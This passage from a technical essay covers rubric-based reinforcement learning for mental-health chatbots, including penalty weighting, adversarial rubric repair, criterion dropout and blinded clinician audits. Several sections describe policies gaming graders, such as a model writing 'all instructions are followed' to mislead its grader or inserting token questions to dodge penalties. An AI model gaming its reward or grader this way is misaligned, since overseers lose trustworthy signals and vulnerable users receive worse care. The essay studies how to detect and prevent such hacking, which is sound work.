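| With the penalty for crisis numbers | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Also requiring a quoted question | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Also splitting the acknowledgement | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Also penalising extra suggestions | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Only from the third row on do the hotlines cost reply B more than they earn.

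A script can check that a quotation occurs in the reply, so the grader only has to decide whether those words meet the criterion. "No sign of risk" also needs a definition, because a cautious grader could count losing a job and lying awake as signs of risk. The clinician might specify that the person has said nothing about death, self-harm or hopelessness.

The policy can try to game the new criteria too. If reply B added a token question about self-harm, it would avoid the penalty for crisis numbers and score 22/28, or 0.79. That is still below reply A, and the man would at least get the question. An empty reply is a bigger worry because it avoids every penalty and earns 11 of the 28 points, only one fewer than reply B. A rubric with more penalties therefore needs positive criteria that give more points for engaging with the person.

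### How large should a penalty be?

A penalty for needless referrals could also make the policy withhold needed ones. How far it does so depends on the weights. Suppose a needed referral earns $a$ points and a needless one costs $b$. A policy that puts the probability of real risk at $q$ gains on average from adding a hotline if

$$q\,a > (1-q)\,b, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

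If the rubric awards 4 points for a needed referral and deducts 5 for a needless one, the policy should refer only when its estimate of the risk is above 56%. Few clinicians would accept that threshold. If they want a referral whenever the risk exceeds 5%, the penalty should be a nineteenth of the reward, or about 0.2 points. In the earlier example, where one conversation in five involved real risk, even this penalty would be just enough for the selective policy to outscore the one that refers everybody.

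The penalty in the layoff rubric can be larger because it applies only if the reply doesn't ask. A policy that is unsure about the man can avoid the penalty by asking him, and it can still give the number. This calculation is only a rough guide for GRPO, because if the replies in a group otherwise tie, a penalty of 0.2 points alone determines how they rank.

### Adding the same criteria to every rubric

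Some faults are bad in any conversation, so a developer can penalise them everywhere. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdvancedIF* while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in their experiments, the model started to write sentences such as "all instructions are followed" that could mislead the grader. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric: the reply must be free of odd artefacts such as long self-evaluations, and its last sentence must be complete.

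These criteria were unusually strong deterrents because a reply earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 if it missed any. A single line of self-praise could therefore reduce the reward to 0. The same criterion would be a much weaker deterrent if it were worth 1 point out of 21.

He and colleagues report that the two criteria solved the problem, and that artefacts and overlong replies returned when they trained without the criteria. They give examples but no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

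They also trained models with two different rewards. The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1 on their benchmark, compared with 53.6 for the one rewarded by the share of criteria met. The benchmark counts only replies that meet every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. That reward would be harsh with a clinician's rubric. If a grader judges each of ten criteria correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, a perfect reply gets full marks only about 60% of the time. The all-or-nothing reward seems better suited to a few essential criteria than to a whole rubric.

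### Attacking the rubric before training

Fixed criteria only cover faults that somebody already knows about. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the others before training starts. (This is a different team from the one behind *Rubric Dropout*.) Their method, RubricArmor, uses several language-model agents and works on one prompt at a time:

1. An attacker writes a reply that should pass every criterion but fail the user, and states what is wrong with it.
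2. A grader applies the rubric. The attack continues only if the reply gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, decides whether the stated fault is real and seriously harms the reply.
4. A repair agent makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault. Each criterion has to check one thing, contain the facts needed to judge it, and not overlap with the others.
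5. The grader confirms that the bad reply now fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the repair hasn't damaged the rest.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted repair.

An attacker trying to game the layoff rubric might write a reply that mentions the job and the secret, asks about self-harm, names a counsellor and suggests a next step, but also praises the man for protecting his wife from the news. This reply would get full marks even though it encourages him to keep hiding the layoff. The clinician may not have thought to penalize that encouragement, and adding a penalty for it would fix the rubric.

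Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, mostly about knowledge, mathematics, code and general chat. Scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original model-written rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The rubrics hardly grew (from an average of 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark), so the gain came from better criteria rather than a longer list.

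The concrete bad reply was essential. When the attacker only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.7%, and on the hardest chat questions it fell below that of the unrepaired rubrics. The researchers suspect that repairs for unconfirmed faults penalise good answers. Revising a wellbeing rubric by asking a model or a committee what might go wrong may therefore make it worse.

The team then trained three small models on 2,000 general chat prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, and some of the benefit carried over to medicine. On HealthBench-Hard, the 7B policy scored 32.2 after training with the repaired rubrics and 29.6 with the original ones, up from 28.9 before training. (The researchers changed the usual scoring, so these figures aren't comparable with other HealthBench results.)

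They call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which seems right. They didn't measure over-crediting, and based on their settings, each run had fewer than 50 updates, which is probably too few for reward hacking to do much damage.

In a wellbeing project, clinicians rather than a model could judge the quality of replies. The judge's mistakes end up in the rubric, and a model might rate a kind but harmful reply as good. The clinicians would only have to review replies that had already earned full marks.

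### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Rubric Dropout changes which criteria count without changing their wording. At each training step, Yang and colleagues hide a random share of each rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and compute the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. They score all replies to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those replies with one another and the comparison would otherwise be unfair. They still test with the full rubric.

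On average, hiding criteria shrinks every reply's lead over its group by the same proportion, and GRPO's scaling removes that effect. The remaining effect is noise, which is greater when the lead comes from fewer criteria. Suppose one reply leads its group by 5 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both lead by 2.5 points on average. But the first reply's lead is either 5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2.5, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 1.1. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than a broadly better reply. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

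The table shows the results for the 8B model. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600, and all scores come from the reference grader:

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late | Science, fall from peak to step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 21.5 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 18.0 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 16.4 |

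Dropout raised scores late in training by 1 to 2 points in medicine and 6 to 7 in science. The policies still got worse after their peak, but more slowly. In medicine, with half the criteria hidden, the training grader still gave false credit on 37% of criteria, down from 40%. Hiding 60% did slightly more harm than good, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

The gain in science is fairly convincing because it appeared at all three model sizes. The gain in medicine could be due to chance. The researchers ran the 4B medical model twice with half the criteria hidden, and its late scores were 26.2 and 23.1. With no criteria hidden, the score was 23.2. The two runs with the same settings differed by 3.1 points, which is more than the whole improvement at 8B.

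Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If "names a source of help" and "provides crisis resources" both reward the same hotline sentence, hiding each independently with a 50% chance removes both only a quarter of the time. The team's second version, Block Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. It scored higher than ordinary dropout in every reported comparison, by 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the 8B model. But the 4B medical comparison used the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs, and the stronger run beat both Block Dropout runs.

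A clinician's rubric may also be too short for this. The medical rubrics in these experiments had about 30 criteria each, while MentalHealthBench appears to have only four or five. With a rubric that short, a developer who follows the rule of keeping three can hide only one or two.

### Writing penalties as the habits appear

Baldo and colleagues add penalties during training. Their counselling experiment used a preference reward model, so it shows how evolving penalties work but not how they would combine with a rubric. A language model looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour and can add at most one penalty every five steps, after a check for duplicates. A smaller model then tests every new reply against all active penalties, and the reward becomes

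$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

If the reward model scores two replies equally, applying one penalty to one of them would lower its chance of being preferred from 50% to 38%. A penalty expires once no sampled reply triggers it.

After 200 steps, the policy trained with the penalties scored 3.80 on MindEval, compared with 3.37 for the policy trained on the reward model alone. Both had declined from their peaks, but the first had fallen much less, from 3.92. Late in training, its replies showed fewer than two of the catalogued habits on average, compared with more than four for the other policy. The same model wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, which might have favoured the method, but two other judges found differences at least as large.

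Using penalties with the retrained reward model also produced a better policy. Without penalties, that model had led to mostly new faults. A developer who rewrites a rubric after one failed run should expect new faults as well, though nobody has repeated this test with a rubric grader.

A rubric would need a smaller penalty, because a deduction of 0.5 would cancel half of the maximum score.

### What penalties might suppress

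The counselling penalties don't seem to have made the policy cold, even though several of them target reassurance and restating. Late in training, the policy trained with the penalties scored 3.79 for therapeutic relationship on MindEval, compared with 3.51 for the policy trained without them. The penalties probably removed some warmth that people don't value.

The results don't cover crises, because MindEval leaves them out and the experiment didn't track referrals. Some of the penalties look risky there. One applies when a reply turns to planning for the future although the person was talking about the present. It would penalise a chatbot for asking a suicidal user what they will do if the thoughts return tonight. Another penalises two or more distinct questions in one reply, which could catch a chatbot that asks about suicidal thoughts and access to pills together. Both rules make sense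 for ordinary counselling, but a model wrote them based on a sample of training replies, without taking emergencies into account.

The penalties for unrequested explanations overlap, so a reply can lose points several times for one explanation. A policy might learn never to explain anything, even when a short explanation would help someone through a panic attack.

A developer can limit this damage by first testing each proposed penalty on good replies, ideally ones clinicians have written for both ordinary and high-risk conversations. A penalty that applies to many of these replies is too broad, though it may only need an exception, such as "unless the person has mentioned self-harm".

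### Adding rewards during training

Two other methods update the rubric during training by adding positive criteria as well. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B model on human-written rubrics for everyday and expert questions. For each prompt, a language model compared eight pairs of replies, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It turned differences the rubric didn't cover into new criteria, about eight per prompt after removing duplicates. The comparing model was instructed to use positive weights, so it wrote a fault as a criterion such as "avoids over-enumeration".

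On AlpacaEval, a general chat benchmark, the win rate was 46.4% with the human-written rubrics alone and 55.0% with the added criteria. Adding a fixed checklist to every rubric gave only 44.4%, which suggests that prompt-specific criteria help more than general ones, although the checklist did help on some other benchmarks. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for the judge's preference for long replies, the new criteria raised the score only from 28.0% to 30.4%, and the untrained model already scored 28.2%. Much of the gain in the uncorrected win rate may therefore come from longer replies, which a wellbeing developer is trying to avoid.

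Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *DR Tulu* to train a model that searches the web and writes long reports. Each question has permanent criteria, and a language model adds new ones after reading a group of replies. The new criteria reward strengths that the existing ones don't cover or penalise shared faults, such as copying sources word for word to get a better citation score. Training without these additions lowered the average score on three benchmarks, including HealthBench, by up to 2 points.

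To keep the list short, Shao and colleagues delete added criteria on which all replies score the same and keep those that separate the replies most. This is sensible for GRPO, since identical scores provide no training signal. It may also concentrate training on the criteria the policy is learning to game. Yang and colleagues tried giving more weight to criteria on which replies differed, and the late medical score fell from 28.2 to 27.0. This experiment was only one run and didn't add new criteria.

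Attacking a rubric before training and updating it during training have different weaknesses, so a developer could use both. RubricArmor can reveal a fault before any policy learns to exploit it, but it misses any exploit the attacker doesn't come up with. The online methods work from the policy's actual behavior, but by the time they detect a problem, training has already begun to reinforce it. Scores from different training steps aren't comparable if the rubric changes, so the developer also needs a fixed rubric for testing. Rezaei and colleagues kept one made up only of human-written criteria.

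Online updates also weaken the clinicians' control, which was one reason to use a rubric. A model may write a criterion at step 130 that no clinician would approve. The developer could hold new criteria until the next pause in training and let a clinician accept or reject them, but this would slow the response to gaming.

### Criteria that should stay fixed

Dropout is hardest to justify for criteria about suicide risk. In the layoff example, a reply that asks about self-harm and then stops already scores 2 points less than one that offers more help but never asks. If dropout hides the criterion about asking, the gap grows to 7 points, and GRPO reinforces the reply that never asks.

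Over many steps, the criterion would keep its average influence, but a policy may train on each conversation only once or twice. The 600 steps in Yang and colleagues' experiments covered the training data about 1.3 times. If a developer goes through the data once and hides half the criteria, then in about half of the conversations with suicidal users, the policy will never be rewarded for asking.

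Yang and colleagues mention that a developer could exempt criteria that must never disappear from dropout, though they haven't tested this. The exemption would also give those criteria more relative weight. In the original layoff rubric, the question about self-harm is worth 5 of 20 points, or 25%. If dropout hides half of the other 15 points on average, the question is worth about 5 of 12.5, or 40%. The clinician may want this, but it increases the reward for gaming a criterion that is always present, so the policy could learn to put the same stock question into every reply.

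These few criteria therefore deserve the most careful grading. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and the grader judges each in a separate call that costs one unit. Using a grader that costs 20 times as much for one criterion would raise the cost of grading each reply from 10 units to 29, while using it for all ten would raise the cost to 200.

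## Clinician audits kept out of training

A rubric rewards only what somebody thought to write down, even when the grading is careful. In a clinician audit, clinicians review the policy's replies, but their verdicts don't feed into the training reward. The policy has therefore had no chance to learn what these reviewers credit, and they can object to things the rubric omits. For example, a clinician who reads a reply praising a user for hiding his layoff from his wife can call it harmful even if no criterion mentions it.

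Model graders seem least reliable in areas like safety, where such objections matter most. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compares four model judges with human experts across 70,000 ratings. The judges' ratings were inflated. They were reliable for guidance and informativeness, less precise for empathy, and partly unreliable for safety and relevance. Li and colleagues also found that model judges missed safety concerns that professionals raised.

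### Designing the audit

An audit needs conversations that played no part in training or in choosing a checkpoint, and that nobody picked because a policy failed on them. If a policy fails at random in one conversation in ten and the developer reruns it on only the conversations where it failed, it will fail in about a tenth of them, which looks like a large improvement although the policy has not changed.

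For each conversation, a clinician compares a reply from an earlier checkpoint with one from a later checkpoint, in random order and without knowing which is which. The blinding is imperfect because a clinician who has seen fifty pairs in which one reply is long and begins with "Okay" will guess that those replies come from the same checkpoint. Spreading the pairs over more clinicians helps because each sees fewer examples of the pattern. It is also better to use clinicians who didn't write the rubric, because the people who wrote it may overlook the same problems they left out of it.

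The clinician first chooses the reply they would prefer the person to receive and gives a one-sentence reason. They fill in a checklist afterwards, because a clinician who read it first would look for the qualities it lists and could miss others. If several clinicians give the same reason and no criterion covers it, the developer has found a gap in the rubric.

Most of the audited replies should be a random sample, but the audit should include extra replies with the highest proxy scores, since a reply can earn a top score by being good or by exploiting a flaw in the grader. Suppose clinicians find serious faults in 10 of 200 random replies and in 20 of 100 top-scoring ones. The 20% rate among the top-scoring replies suggests that the grader is rewarding these faults. The policy's overall fault rate is still about 5%, as in the random sample, and pooling all 300 replies would overstate it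 as 10%.

Clinicians should also read whole conversations. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) points out that each reply may look benign while the interaction as a whole is risky. Pombal and colleagues give the cumulative effect of over-reassurance as an example, and OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages.

Single replies allow a cleaner comparison, because both checkpoints continue the same conversation. In a whole conversation, the user reacts to what the chatbot says, so the two conversations soon diverge. Transluce dealt with this by having the same 157 simulated users talk to different models. An audit can do the same, but it would then rely on simulated users.

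### How many conversations?

If the two checkpoints are equally good, clinicians should prefer the earlier one in about 50% of pairs. The number of pairs needed to detect a true preference of $p$ is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. For a preference of 60%, $n$ is 194. A preference of 70% needs 47 pairs, while 55% needs 783. At ten minutes per pair, 194 pairs would take about 32 hours of clinicians' time, which most developers can afford. Detecting a slight decline is more expensive, since 783 pairs would take about 130 hours.

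These figures assume that every pair produces a decision. If clinicians call a fifth of the pairs a tie, the developer needs 243 pairs to get 194 decisions. Careless or arbitrary choices raise the number of pairs needed even more. If a quarter of the verdicts are effectively random, a 60% preference shrinks to 57.5%, and detecting it takes about 347 pairs.

Ruling out rare failures takes a large audit. If clinicians read 300 conversations with suicidal users and find no dangerous reply, they can only just rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, because a 1% rate would still produce that result 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% of the time. A slightly lower rate remains possible. OpenAI has estimated that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT, and 1% of them would be 12,000 people. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations with no dangerous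 reply.

Clinicians can also miss failures. If they notice only 80% of dangerous replies and find none in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.25%. Similar conversations also provide less evidence. If all 300 came from ten simulated users and failures had a correlation of 0.1 among conversations with the same user, they would provide only as much evidence as about 77 independent conversations, and the true rate could be nearly 4%. Automated detectors can search many more conversations for known faults, so clinicians should spend their time looking for faults that nobody has described yet.

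### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Clinician audits rely on clinicians being able to recognise a better reply. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, give a reason to doubt that they can. They had three psychiatrists rate 360 single replies by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same detailed rubric, with eight 5-point scales, after spending 90 minutes practising with it and discussing it together. No model was being trained, so the study concerns clinicians' judgement in general.

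The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, in a form that statisticians call ICC(2,1):

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}$ is the variance from real differences between replies, $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$ is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance, such as from one psychiatrist liking a particular reply that another dislikes. A value of 1 would mean the raters gave identical marks.

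The paper's headline range, 0.087 to 0.295, is the reliability of a single psychiatrist's mark. The average of all three marks is more reliable, and the paper reports this separately as ICC(2,k). A standard formula links the two. If one rater has a reliability of $\rho$, the average of $m$ raters has

$$\rho_m = \frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For correctness, this turns 0.204 into 0.43 with three raters, which matches the published value. With a single-rater reliability of 0.2, it takes sixteen raters to reach 0.8. The last column of the table applies the same formula to each scale:

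| Scale | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 16 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 16 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 12 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 11 |
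| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |

Clinical raters seem to agree far more easily on how depressed a simulated patient is than on how good a reply is. *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025) reports an ICC(2,1) of 0.90 for experts' total scores on a structured depression scale, though single items ranged from 0.63 to 0.98.

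Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different clinical philosophies, which they explored in interviews. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone and was fairly content if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat. Psychiatrist C looked for cultural context and wanted the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on boundaries, while A gave 3s, 4s and 5s.

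Most of this seems convincing, but the study can't show how much of the disagreement is principled. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows whether they would have given the same marks a week later. The interviews came after the ratings, and people can find good reasons for marks they gave on a hunch. The paper also describes 5 as the best mark on every scale but later treats C's high marks on the two harm scales as more harm. If 5 was the best, C considered the replies safer than the other two did.

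### More raters or more pairs?

Having sixteen psychiatrists judge every reply would make an audit prohibitively expensive. A developer who wants to know which checkpoint is better on average doesn't need a reliable mark for each reply, because random disagreement averages out over many pairs. It is therefore usually better to have one clinician judge each of 194 pairs than to have sixteen judge the same twelve pairs.

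Comparing pairs also removes differences in strictness, just as GRPO removes a grader's general severity. This could matter a lot on the boundaries scale, where A's average mark was 3.8 and C's was 2.1. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 on this scale, and the researchers conclude that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. But the ICC is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists ranked the replies somewhat similarly, and a large difference in strictness can make alpha negative even when raters don't score in opposite directions. Pairing would still leave many ties, because C would have given both replies a 2 in about 85% of random pairs, and a tie doesn't show which reply is better.

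Having clinicians judge more pairs doesn't average out differences in their philosophies. Suppose clinicians' long-run preferences for the earlier checkpoint vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The choice of clinicians alone then adds a standard error of 8.7 points with a panel of three, or 4.3 points with a panel of twelve. Having only 194 pairs adds a standard error of 3.6 points. The developer should therefore recruit a dozen clinicians with different training and give each of them about sixteen pairs, plus a few pairs that everyone judges to measure agreement.

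An average can also hide disagreement between clinicians. If a reply gives the man a crisis line straight away, one clinician might give it a 5 for caution and another a 1 for not listening. The average is 3, the same as if both had found it mediocre. A 60% preference for the earlier checkpoint could mean that every clinician slightly prefers it, or that half choose it 90% of the time and half only 30%. If the clinicians are divided, more data won't settle the matter, because somebody has to decide which kind of care the chatbot should give.

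Jafari and colleagues recommend asking clinicians to state their approach before rating and keeping the ratings separate by approach. They also suggest treating disagreement as a reason for closer human review. In their data, clinicians disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least on replies about ADHD.

### Why narrower questions get more agreement

Clinicians agreed much more closely in the validation of VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed by researchers at the mental health company Spring Health. The first round was discouraging, though, because two clinicians rating the same simulated conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. The model grader was also far too generous. Belli and colleagues report that it rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the clinicians,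 and never rated it as actively damaging, as the clinicians did 7% of the time.

The team then revised the rubric and the grader and trained the raters more thoroughly. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 new simulated conversations, with three rating each one. Alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement, was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between their consensus and GPT-4o as the grader.

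| | Psychiatrist study | VERA-MH, first round | VERA-MH, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| What they rated | Single replies | Whole conversations | Whole conversations |
| Rating form | Eight 5-point scales | Five topics, five unclear categories | Five topics, 30 defined items |
| Preparation | 90-minute session | Limited training | Training, then feedback between batches |
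| Two clinicians gave the same rating | – | 43% | 83% |
| Alpha over all ratings | 0.15 | – | 0.77 |

The validation paper reports that clinicians disagreed 25% of the time, but that figure counts every case in which any of the three dissented. Comparing two clinicians at a time, as in the first round, gives 229 disagreements in 1,350 comparisons, or 17%.

The new questions probably explain part of the improvement. Raters can check a transcript for "at least 1 clear, direct question" about safety with less personal judgment than they need to score warmth on a 5-point scale. But the training, the raters and the conversations changed too, so nobody can say how much the questions contributed. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared habits may have raised their agreement.

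Precise questions also remove some disagreements by settling them in advance. Under the VERA-MH rubric, a chatbot that doesn't remind the user that it is an AI gets at most a "suboptimal" rating for boundaries. Psychiatrists A and C disagreed on this issue, but both could apply the rule consistently even if A considered it unnecessary. High agreement therefore shows that clinicians apply the rule the same way, but not that the rule is good.

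An audit of only narrow questions would be a second rubric with its own gaps. Huang and colleagues dropped two therapy skills from TherapyGym's reward because clinicians couldn't agree on them. That is sensible for a reward, but such skills may still matter to patients, so they belong in the audit. A good compromise is to use narrow questions to estimate how often dangerous failures occur, and clinicians' open preferences to track whether the replies are getting better or worse.

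Clear rules didn't prevent serious disagreements between clinicians. The most common in the validation was between the two extreme ratings, "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A single item on the form can move a rating from one extreme to the other, so two clinicians who disagree about one detail can give opposite ratings. A developer should record each clinician's independent rating, then have the clinicians discuss these cases.

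The audit is still needed even though the grader closely matched the clinicians. Depending on the model, the grader caught 77 to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put at high potential for harm. None of the chatbots it judged had been trained against it, and a policy that is trained against it could learn to produce the failures it misses. Its agreement with the clinicians also varied by chatbot. With GPT-4o as the grader, alpha was 0.92 on GPT-4o's own conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's. Practice ratings suggested that clinicians were less consistent on longer replies with many parts, so a policy that learns to write longer replies may also become harder to audit.

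Agreement figures can mislead when they aren't corrected for chance. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) used a model grader to guide revisions of 267 replies, without training the model that wrote them. One clinician, who didn't know which version was which, gave the originals an average of 4.26 out of 5 and the revisions 4.69. Three clinicians agreed 96% of the time on whether the revised replies were adequate, but nearly all the replies were. If three clinicians each marked a random 1% of replies as inadequate, they would all agree 97% of the time by chance.

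### How an audit wears out

An audit is useful only if the developer acts on it, but doing so makes it less useful as an independent check. Suppose clinicians notice that the policy praises people for hiding bad news, and the developer adds a criterion against this and resumes training. If clinicians then review the same conversations, they will probably find that the praise has gone. This shows that the repair worked, but because the audit has now influenced training, a clean result is only weak evidence about how the policy behaves in other conversations.

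The first audit will also have missed some faults by chance. A fault that affects one conversation in 300 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 300. New conversations give it another chance to appear, including in situations the first sample didn't contain.

Using an audit to choose between checkpoints makes its result less reliable, even if nobody changes the rubric. Suppose a developer compares five later checkpoints with an earlier one, using a separate set of 194 pairs for each comparison. If all the checkpoints are equally good, clinicians will still prefer the luckiest of the five about 54% of the time on average, by chance alone. With twenty later checkpoints, the figure rises to 57%. The developer should therefore audit the winner again on conversations it has not used before.

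A published set of conversations may end up in a later model's training data even if the developer doesn't intend it, and the set is then less useful as a test. OpenAI released MentalHealthBench as an open benchmark, so it can't serve as a held-out audit, however good its conversations are. Pombal and colleagues also point out that fixed test sets are easier to overfit.

A developer with 900 suitable conversations could divide them into three sets of 300 at the start. Clinicians use the first set during training, and their findings can change the rubric. They use the second after the rubric has changed. The third stays sealed until the developer has chosen the policy it wants to release. If the policy fails that final audit and goes back to training, the third set is no longer sealed, so the next candidate needs new conversations for its final audit. The old sets remain useful for checking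 that known faults haven't returned.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes the October 2025 update to ChatGPT, is the nearest thing to a published clinician audit by a large developer. External experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The review was large and the improvement is probably real, but the two released models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show whether quality rose and then fell during training.

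OpenAI also ran automated evaluations for the update, using cases chosen because its existing models had handled them poorly. It acknowledges that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Difficult cases are useful for finding faults, but they can exaggerate an improvement, because even an unchanged model looks better on a second attempt at cases it failed.

Transluce's evaluation is more independent. It found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of simulated conversations, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. However, automated judges scored the conversations, and human labels were one of several checks. Transluce has released the transcripts and more than a million judge results, so clinicians could now review a sample, starting with the conversations that the judges scored best.

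No developer appears to have published an audit that combines sealed conversations, blinded checkpoints and an open preference. The closest example for a policy trained on clinical scores is TherapyGym, in which blinded clinicians rated the policy before and after training. However, they had only the training grader's scale, so they could not record faults that it omits.

### Whether users fare better

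Even a perfect audit shows only what clinicians think of a transcript. One psychiatrist told Jafari and colleagues, "There's no blood test for a good response." Another pointed out that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. A transcript also doesn't show how isolated the user is or what they did after the conversation, such as whether they confided in a spouse.

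Researchers know little about these later effects. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* of 119 papers on the mental health harms of language-model chatbots. The review lists 22 types of harm, but concludes that it remains unclear how often hallucination, bias and sycophancy occur or how each affects users.

Randomised trials could fill part of the gap. People with depression who used a chatbot based on a language model have improved more than people on a waiting list, but that comparison doesn't show which way of training the chatbot is best. To compare training methods, a developer would have to randomly assign consenting users to two versions that were trained differently and had both passed the safety audit, then ask a few weeks later about their mood, their sleep and whether they had talked to anyone.

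Such a trial needs many people, because two versions of the same chatbot probably differ only slightly. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 1,570 people per version, or 3,140 if only half of them answer the later questions. This is feasible for a popular app. Suicide attempts are too rare to compare in a trial of that size, so developers will still depend on clinicians reading transcripts to assess the worst outcomes.

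A trial could also test the audit itself. If clinicians preferred version A but its users fared worse, the developer would have good reason to distrust that preference. Each trial provides only one such comparison, so showing that clinicians' preferences predict outcomes would take several. Checking whether users whose conversations got high marks did better later would be easier but could be misleading, because people with milder problems may have smoother conversations and also recover sooner, whatever the chatbot says.
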